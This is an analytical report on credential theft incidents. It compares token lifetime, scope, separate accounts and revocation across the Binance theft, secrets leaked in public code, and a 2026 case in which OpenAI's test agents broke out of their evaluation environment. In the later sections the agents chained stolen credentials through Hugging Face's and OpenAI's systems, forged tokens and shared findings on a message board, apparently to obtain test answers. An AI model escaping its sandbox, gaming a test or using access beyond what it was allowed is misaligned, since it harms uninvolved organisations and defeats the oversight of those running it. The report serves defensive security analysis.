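*Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets*, published by Microsoft on 5 November 2026, describes attackers who found application secrets in public code and used them to enter company tenants. An application secret is a password that a program uses to sign in as itself, so no employee has to confirm the sign-in on a phone. A tenant is an organisation's own area of Microsoft's cloud, with its accounts, data and settings.

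The program exchanges the secret for an access token. A thief who has the secret can do the same until it expires or an administrator removes it. Even if all of an organisation's access tokens expire within an hour, a thief who finds the secret in public code can keep getting new ones.

Storing no secret would probably have helped most. With a workload identity, the developer has nothing to paste into the code. Some programs can't use one because they run on machines whose platform can't verify their identity. For these, fast revocation matters most. Deleting the secret from public view, as many website owners did in the study by Demir and colleagues, doesn't revoke it. The damage then depends on the secret's scope. An intruder with the secret of a program that reads one calendar can reach only that calendar, but the secret of a program that manages accounts may give access to the whole tenant.

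AI agents probably help attackers more with using such secrets than with finding them. Ordinary software already tried planted AWS keys quickly, but those are easy to recognise. An agent can read the code around an unfamiliar secret, work out which service it belongs to and test what it permits. If this takes little effort, attackers may start using keys for obscure services that they used to ignore. This prediction is a guess, and the older planted-key tests can't confirm it.

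### Binance

The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was much larger, but the role of long-lived tokens in it is less certain. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that the break-in began in June and that the hackers took the money within minutes on 29 October.

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) summarises Binance's investigation. In June, a member of Binance's wallet development team tried to install an AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program software engineers use to install other programs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the relevant credentials.

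That prompt revocation may well have made any stolen credentials useless, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallet team. In September they offered another engineer a job interview at a fake company. The interview exercise contained malicious code, which gave them control of the engineer's computer.

#### The internal AI tool

On 20 October the hackers used one of Binance's own AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only this step was new, because the AI belonged to the victim. The other steps Segal lists are a tampered installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software or changes to running systems.

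It is unclear from Segal's comment whose permissions the AI tool used, and the right remedy depends on this. If it used those of the engineer whose computer the hackers controlled, it saved them effort but gave them no access beyond the engineer's own, so the important step was isolating that computer. If it used its own account, shared by many engineers, it gave the hackers a route from one engineer's machine to the others', and separate identities with narrow permissions would have blocked that route.

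#### Withdrawals without a stolen wallet key

In its *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, Binance said its first findings suggested that hackers had gained access to a service container through an engineer's laptop and submitted unauthorised withdrawals from it. Binance's own systems apparently then signed the withdrawals. A cryptocurrency transfer needs a signature made with the wallet's private key, but the company said it had found no evidence that the hackers had stolen any keys.

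If so, the theft is a very large example of the main objection to brokers. The secret stayed where it belonged, but the trusted service used it for anyone who could ask. Shorter-lived tokens wouldn't have helped against a theft that took minutes, especially since the hackers controlled engineers' computers and could have waited for fresh tokens.

Narrower scope is again the most likely remedy. Segal names the deployment permission as one link in the chain, which is close to an expert judgement in favour of narrowing it, but doesn't claim that doing so would have prevented the theft. A limit on withdrawals might have helped more. If the service had needed a second approval from someone outside the engineering team to send more than $50 million an hour, the hackers would have got less than 1% of the total in the first hour. Such a limit would also have delayed some customers, because an exchange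 has to move large sums quickly, and Binance would have had to choose between those delays and a small risk of an enormous loss.

Segal advises engineers to run unfamiliar code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted afterwards. Malicious code there would find no work credentials to steal.

Segal also gives one reason companies may revoke credentials late. An engineer who reports a suspected malicious interview exercise has to admit to job hunting on a company laptop. Segal recommends that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone who makes such a report, and says there is no information on whether this problem caused any delay at Binance.

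Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reported that Binance rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials after the theft. By 30 October, Binance's partners had frozen about $3 billion, a little under half of the stolen money.

### Comparing the remedies

The table gives a judgement on each of the four changes in each case. All the entries are inferences from the published accounts.

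| | Shorter lifetime | Narrower scope | Separate accounts | Faster revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Little for access tokens, possibly a lot for refresh tokens | A lot | Little, since each customer had its own tokens | Some, since the exports went on for at least ten days |
| METR | Little while the intruder could return to the server | A lot, through a spending cap | Some, through quicker tracing | A lot |
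| Secrets in public code | A lot for the secret, little for the tokens it produces | Depends on the application | Some, if several applications shared a secret | A lot |
| Binance | Little | A lot | Depends on how the AI tool signed in | Little, unless Binance had noticed the September break-in |

Narrower scope looks like the strongest remedy partly because of hindsight. Anyone who knows that the intruder exported support cases can name the permission that Drift should not have had. Salesloft's customers would have had to identify it beforehand, among many others, without breaking the product. Noyan's classifier often withheld permissions that tasks needed, which suggests how hard that is. The four cases show the damage that over-broad permissions allowed when tokens were stolen, but not how much work narrower permissions would have interrupted in the years before.

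Short token lifetimes look less effective in the table for a different reason. In at least two of the cases, the intruder kept control of a machine and could have collected new tokens there. Expiry works best against a thief who copies a credential once and leaves, and such a theft is less likely to become a well-known incident if the token expires.

Expiry also works when the owner notices nothing, an advantage the table doesn't capture. Salesloft took 12 days from the first known misuse to revoke the Salesforce tokens, and METR's key worked for the thief for three weeks. Attackers can now move much faster. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal group that Google observed using a team of AI agents to collect thousands of credentials in that time. An owner who has to notice each theft and revoke credentials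 by hand will not keep up with such a group.

Short lifetimes may make stolen tokens less useful to thieves who pass them on. Another group in Google's findings, TeamPCP, steals credentials through tampered software packages and makes money by selling them or by working with extortion gangs. A token that expired ten minutes after the theft would usually be worthless by the time a buyer received it, though a refresh token or an application secret would not.

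### The limits of case reports

Each of these accounts describes a failure. A company whose stolen token had expired before the thief tried it would have little to report, and might never learn of the theft. Nobody counts the long-lived tokens that no one stole, either. To find out how much a long lifetime raises the risk, a researcher would need to calculate

(thefts of long-lived tokens ÷ long-lived tokens in use) ÷ (thefts of short-lived tokens ÷ short-lived tokens in use)

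Case reports give part of the first and third numbers and neither of the other two. Suppose 900 companies use long-lived tokens, 100 use short-lived ones, and thieves succeed against 2% of each group. They would steal long-lived tokens from 18 companies and short-lived tokens from 2. Long-lived tokens would account for 90% of the thefts in the reports, even though a token's lifetime didn't affect the chance of theft.

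The direction of the bias isn't clear. Thefts that fail because the token has expired go unreported, which hides the successes of short lifetimes. But companies that lose a little money through an old key may also keep quiet, so some of the failures of long lifetimes are missing too.

Victims decide what to publish and when. METR disclosed the theft it suffered in March at the end of August, after showing the post to several of the AI companies it works with and making minor wording changes in response to their comments. Nothing suggests that these changes hid anything important. METR was unusually open, because it was under no evident pressure to publish a near-miss and most organisations would find it easier to say nothing about a stolen key that cost them no money.

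Early accounts also change. In its advisory of 26 August 2025, Google reported that Salesloft had indicated the campaign hadn't affected customers who didn't use the Salesforce integration. Two days later Google told all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the platform as potentially compromised. Binance called its November account an initial report, and later findings may change what is known about the AI tool's role.

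Some later accounts of these thefts add errors. Google counted 700 organisations as "potentially impacted", but Adversa AI's guide describes more than 700 as "breached" and lists Google among the victims. Google said it had never been a Drift customer and was not affected. The headline of Landymore's article attributes the Binance theft to employees who were "vibe coding", or letting AI write their software. But the employee in June was only trying to install a coding tool. Binance replaced that computer, and the hackers got back in through a fake interview three months later.

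Two of the sources on these incidents have commercial reasons to stress some causes over others, though this doesn't make either of them wrong. Segal's company makes software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm whose investigators helped write the Drift account, was working for Salesloft by the time of the August update.

Even a complete and honest report of a single theft can't show how much each property of the stolen credential contributed to the damage. Drift's refresh tokens kept working, gave access to a great deal and were stored in one place, and the intruder could use them from anywhere. Changing any one of these properties might have reduced the damage. Reports would be easier to compare if victims routinely published the credential's set lifetime, its permissions, the number of programs that used it, and the times of theft,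 first misuse, detection and revocation. METR's post, one of the most detailed of its kind, omits the key's set lifetime.

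## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for companies and researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies believe the models were looking for the solutions to the test. Once inside, the models spread mainly by finding one credential after another.

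Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, which ran the models, have both published detailed accounts, which is rare. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), dated 27 July, Hugging Face gives a timeline and admits several of its own mistakes. OpenAI published a technical report in August. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) quotes the Hugging Face timeline at length and picks out the credentials in it. Delinea sells credential management, so it tends to recommend its own products, but its facts come mostly from Hugging Face.

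### Scale and duration

Hugging Face's first account made the intrusion sound shorter than it was. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the intruder had moved through several clusters "over a weekend". The later timeline covers about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July (all times are UTC). By Hugging Face's count, the intruder spent about two and a half of those days inside the company's systems.

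These figures mostly measure different things. OpenAI dates the first disclosure of Hugging Face's secrets to 04:38 on Saturday, 11 July. The last recorded action came just under 58 hours (2.4 days) later. Much of the lateral movement happened that weekend, but the agents had spent the previous two days preparing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) goes back to 26 June because it also covers what the agents did inside OpenAI.

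OpenAI found that agents in many separate test runs took part, using two different models, and shared their discoveries on an improvised message board. One agent could therefore use a credential that another had found. Early reports had described a single agent.

The intruder's actions were spread very unevenly over time. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts 7,677 of them, or 44%, on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. The true total is probably higher, since Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered from logs.

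### Following the credentials

#### User tokens in a public dataset

On 10 July an agent found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face and posted them on the message board. Anyone with the tokens could read and change the owners' accounts. Leaks like this are common on the site. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 working credentials in its public datasets.

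A lifetime of a few minutes would probably have made these tokens useless, because a token in a published dataset is usually much older than that. It probably wouldn't have stopped the intrusion, though, because the agents' next step was to upload their own dataset, and anyone can open an account and do that.

#### Secrets in a worker's environment

Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets on servers called workers. At 04:38 on 11 July, a flaw let the agents read one worker's environment variables, which held AWS keys and a static password for an internal database. By 16:07 they were running their own code on a worker, and they eventually ran code on 41 workers.

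The agents logged in to the database at 19:59, more than 15 hours after they could first read the password. If the password had changed every hour, the one they first had access to would have expired long before then. But a shorter lifetime alone would not have prevented the login, because by that time the agents had controlled a worker for almost four hours and could have read the new password.

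Keeping the password off the worker would have prevented the first disclosure. It would have helped less once the agents controlled the worker, because they could have requested database access using the worker's identity.

#### The server's own identity

Programs on an AWS server can request temporary credentials for the server's own identity. The agents collected these credentials and used them from addresses at two outside hosting companies. The credentials were short-lived, but an agent on the server could request more.

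The credentials' narrow scope did a lot to limit the intrusion. According to Delinea, AWS denied every attempt to change Hugging Face's cloud resources, and the agents also failed in 84 operations against the credential store and cluster keys. In OpenAI's account, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, used a server's identity to inspect that server and its pod. The cluster denied the agent's requests for a wider listing and for stored Secrets.

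#### Issued tokens that lasted 24 hours

Another agent used a server's identity to request new tokens belonging to the storage driver, the software that connects pods to disks. The cluster issued them, each valid for 24 hours.

Shortening the lifetime of those tokens would have achieved almost nothing. With a ten-minute lifetime, the shortest Kubernetes allows, the agent would have had to request a new token 144 times a day instead of once, which is easy for software.

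The storage driver's account could create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no rule rejected privileged ones. The agents used this to take full control of one server and then spread to eleven. Removing the account's permission to create pods or rejecting privileged pods would have blocked this step.

*Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), an analysis that trackr.live drafted with AI and had a person review, says that restricting token audiences probably wouldn't have helped. A program allowed to request tokens can also choose their audience within certain limits, and this request would very likely have met them.

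#### One object with 136 keys

Between 20:23 and 21:32 that evening, the agents read the cluster's stored Secrets, including one object that held 136 keys. Hugging Face wrote that everything that followed, that day and the next, stemmed from it.

Encrypting the stored object would not have protected it. According to trackr.live, encryption guards against disk theft, but the cluster decrypts a Secret for any account with permission to read it. Splitting the object into 136 would have helped only if different accounts could read different objects. The better remedy is to remove as many of the keys as possible.

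One of the 136 was a reusable key for joining machines to Hugging Face's private network, which runs on software from Tailscale. The agents used it to enrol 181 machines. According to Tailscale, each received the same access as a machine that runs automated software tests. A single-use key would have enrolled one machine at most. Tailscale argues this key didn't need to exist, because a test machine can prove its workload identity and get a short-lived credential instead. The company has an interest in promoting that feature, but it also admits it should have been able to prevent the misuse of its product.

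#### A credential shared across clusters

The object also held the credential for a connector, the broker through which Hugging Face's staff and software reached its clusters. The company had given every cluster's connector the same credential, with full administrator rights. It said that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". The agents gained control of two clusters within one second.

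Separate accounts would have broken this link completely if each cluster had stored only its own connector's credential, because the credential the agents found would have been for the cluster they were already in.

Hugging Face and OpenAI disagree about how much access the connector credential gave the agents. Hugging Face says that the agents gained administrator rights on two clusters almost at once and later reached most of the clusters with the same setup. OpenAI reports administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, where the agents listed the contents, and a privileged pod in another. OpenAI also says that the agents got the credential with a worker's service account token. If both descriptions are right, the agents may have had two ways to get the credential, and blocking one would have left the other open.

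#### A signing key

The stolen secrets also included a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. The agents could use it to forge new tokens at any time, so a shorter token lifetime would not have helped.

Reports differ on what the forged tokens gave access to. Delinea, working from Hugging Face's timeline, writes that the only observed use was to read the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI reports that an agent used one of the tokens to download a private 731-megabyte file of test material from a user's account.

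Keeping the key in dedicated signing hardware would have prevented the theft. According to trackr.live, the hardware isn't enough if the program that requests signatures can have anything signed. The signing service should also check who each token is for, which service it names and how long it lasts.

### How quickly the agents used credentials

According to the published times, several credentials were in use or held by other agents within an hour. The times in the table come from OpenAI, except the time of the network key's first use, which comes from Delinea.

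| Credential | When agents obtained it | Next recorded step | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed login for another company's storage service | 9 July, 18:14 | Used at 18:59 | 45 minutes |
| Secrets from the worker's environment | 11 July, 04:38 | Posted for other agents at 05:04 | 26 minutes |
| Private network key | 11 July, 20:18 | Used at 21:23 | 65 minutes |
| Shared connector credential | Shortly before midnight on 11 July | Used around midnight | Apparently minutes |
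| Signing key for OpenAI's package service | 13 July, 08:46 | Forged administrator token in wide use by 09:16 | At most 30 minutes |

Delinea puts the first use of the connector credential at 22:43, over an hour earlier than OpenAI does, so these delays are approximate.

By the earlier formula, an hour-long token copied at a random moment has a 57% chance of still working 26 minutes later and a 25% chance after 45 minutes. A five-minute token would have expired in both cases. Expiry would have most hindered agents that had only a copied token. For example, one GPT-5.6 agent took a Hugging Face credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. If the credential had expired, the agent could not have read them unless another agent posted a replacement.

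These delays are also weak evidence of how fast the agents could have been. The password never changed, so the agents had no need to hurry, and they might have moved faster if the credentials had been about to expire.

### Which changes would have broken each link

The entries below are inferences from the published accounts. Each considers one change by itself and assumes that the agents didn't find another route.

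| Credential | Shorter lifetime | Narrower scope | Separate accounts | Fewer stored secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed user tokens | Probably | Partly, if the tokens were read-only | No | Yes, if owners had kept them out of the data |
| Database password | No, once agents controlled a worker | Partly, by limiting what it could read | No | Only before agents controlled a worker |
| Server identity | No | Yes, by removing the right to request other accounts' tokens | No | No, since the server obtains it on request |
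| 24-hour issued tokens | No | Yes | No | No |
| Object with 136 keys | Depends on each key | Yes, by limiting who could read it | Yes, with separate objects | Yes |
| Private network key | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Shared connector credential | Unlikely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signing key | No | Partly, with a separate key for each service | No | Yes, with checks on what gets signed |

Removing the server's right to request tokens would be difficult, since it has to deliver them to its pods. Kubernetes' advice to keep powerful pods away from untrusted ones may not work for a storage driver, which often has to run on every server, so the driver's account needs to have few permissions.

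Restricting where credentials work would also have helped with several of them, though the table doesn't list it. Hugging Face's logs recorded requests with server credentials coming from unrelated hosting companies, and 181 supposed test machines joining the network, mostly from one outside sandbox. Delinea points out that nothing used that information to refuse the requests.

### Limited harm, and some reasons for it

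The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seem to relate to the test, according to the Hugging Face summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They also read operational records of searches. Hugging Face found no writes to the internal database, no sign of bulk copying from it, and no tampering with public models, datasets or software packages.

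The company itself lost more. OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and collected production database passwords, tokens for the company's messaging system and dozens of keys for outside services. They also used a stolen key to change a private repository and propose an edit to its code, but nothing they wrote went into use.

Permissions prevented some of the harm without anyone having to notice the intrusion. The agents never reached the main production database, because it accepted connections only over a private link from approved addresses. A policy also stopped them from changing the scripts that build Hugging Face's software.

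The agents' aims probably mattered as well. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had run every destructive cloud request as a simulation. A ransom gang would have used the same administrator rights very differently, so the small loss is weak evidence that Hugging Face's credentials were well designed.

### The 956 secrets at OpenAI

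Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems through a service that supplied software packages to the test runs. OpenAI had given many of those runs the same credential for the service. In late June, agents used that credential and a flaw in the service to gain administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July and removed the shared credential from new runs.

On 9 July the agents obtained new tokens, valid for a year, from the rebuilt service. The tokens carried no administrator rights, and the agents tried and failed to gain those rights. Four days later, agents stole the service's signing key, which let them make administrator tokens at will. This made the key much more dangerous than the year-long tokens, even if the tokens it produced were short-lived.

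On 19 July a different OpenAI model, in another test run, found signing-key material that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the service's storage, and used the key to regain administrator access. By 14:43 the agents had obtained more tokens and read 956 secrets from the company's secret manager, including master keys for the package service and credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

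This was a separate incident, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. It was a similar failure on a larger scale, since access to one store exposed 956 secrets, compared with the 136 exposed by one object at Hugging Face. A secrets manager helps only if each program can read just the few secrets it needs.

Faster revocation would also have helped. The key still worked on 19 July because OpenAI hadn't yet discovered its theft. An alert fired at 12:03 that day, more than two and a half hours before the agents had read the 956 secrets, but responders didn't begin stopping the test runs until 17:37.

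### What the two companies changed

Hugging Face replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, including those on clusters the agents had never entered. Delinea presents this as a consequence of sharing and storing long-lived credentials, because Hugging Face couldn't show which ones were safe. That seems right, though a careful company might have replaced them all anyway after an intrusion this broad.

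Hugging Face also blocked pods from requesting their server's credentials, set stricter rules on which pods its clusters accept, and moved more programs to workload identity. It shut down the shared connector and is rebuilding it. The company has committed to restricting where tokens can be used and flagging any that appear elsewhere. Its monitoring had correctly linked the signs of the attack but rated the alert too low to call anyone, so the company changed that.

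OpenAI removed the package service from its research environment. It now runs risky code in stronger isolation and allows much less outbound network traffic. Its new monitoring covers models' written reasoning as well as their actions. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

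OpenAI's published plan has much more on isolation, monitoring and training than on credentials. It names least privilege as a basic principle but sets no limits on how long research credentials can last or how many programs can share one.

### Whether agents change the problem

Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the intrusion was mostly an ordinary failure of design and operations. OpenAI put supposedly isolated agents next to a service that all of them could write to and that could reach the internet. Many runs signed in with the same credential, so the service could not tell them apart. OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents scanning the network on 27 June and advised that the test could continue. After one clean-up, the material needed to break in again was still readable.

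Elastic, which sells security monitoring, supports part of this argument, saying its existing detection rules already look for the kinds of behaviour seen at Hugging Face. But detection rules can't do much by themselves, since Hugging Face's own monitoring also recognised the attack and nobody responded in time.

OpenAI accepts that basic precautions still matter, but argues that defenders can no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or proceeds one step at a time. Agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look harmless separately. Platformer complains in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications.

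OpenAI has some reason to favor this reading, because an unprecedented attack is less embarrassing than a shared password and a missed alert. But METR also describes agents coordinating a hack over several days, and there is real evidence that the agents kept looking for other ways to get the answer where a person might have given up. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

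The disagreement is partly about what a human attacker would have needed. trackr.live thinks speed was the less important factor, since a person with the connector credential could have taken over the same clusters "by lunch". Delinea agrees that the individual weaknesses were ordinary, but thinks that finding a way to chain them used to take more resources than most attackers had.

The number of actions suggests that both are right. Delinea counts only 271 actions in the three phases of movement through Hugging Face's internal systems. At one minute per action, a person who already knew the route could repeat those 271 in about four and a half hours. All 17,600 actions, most of which failed, would take 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. A skilled person would skip many of the failures, so this probably overstates the difference.

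Horatau's explanation fits the causes better. Narrower permissions, separate connector accounts and fewer stored keys would have hindered human intruders and agents alike, and Hugging Face could have made all three changes before July. OpenAI's argument is stronger on how long a company can safely delay such changes. The agents went from running code in one pod to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours, during a weekend when the alert didn't page anyone.

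The comparison with people is still a guess. A better test would be to give a skilled human team the same starting point in a copy of Hugging Face's network and count how many of these credentials they find in 58 hours. Neither company has reported doing this.
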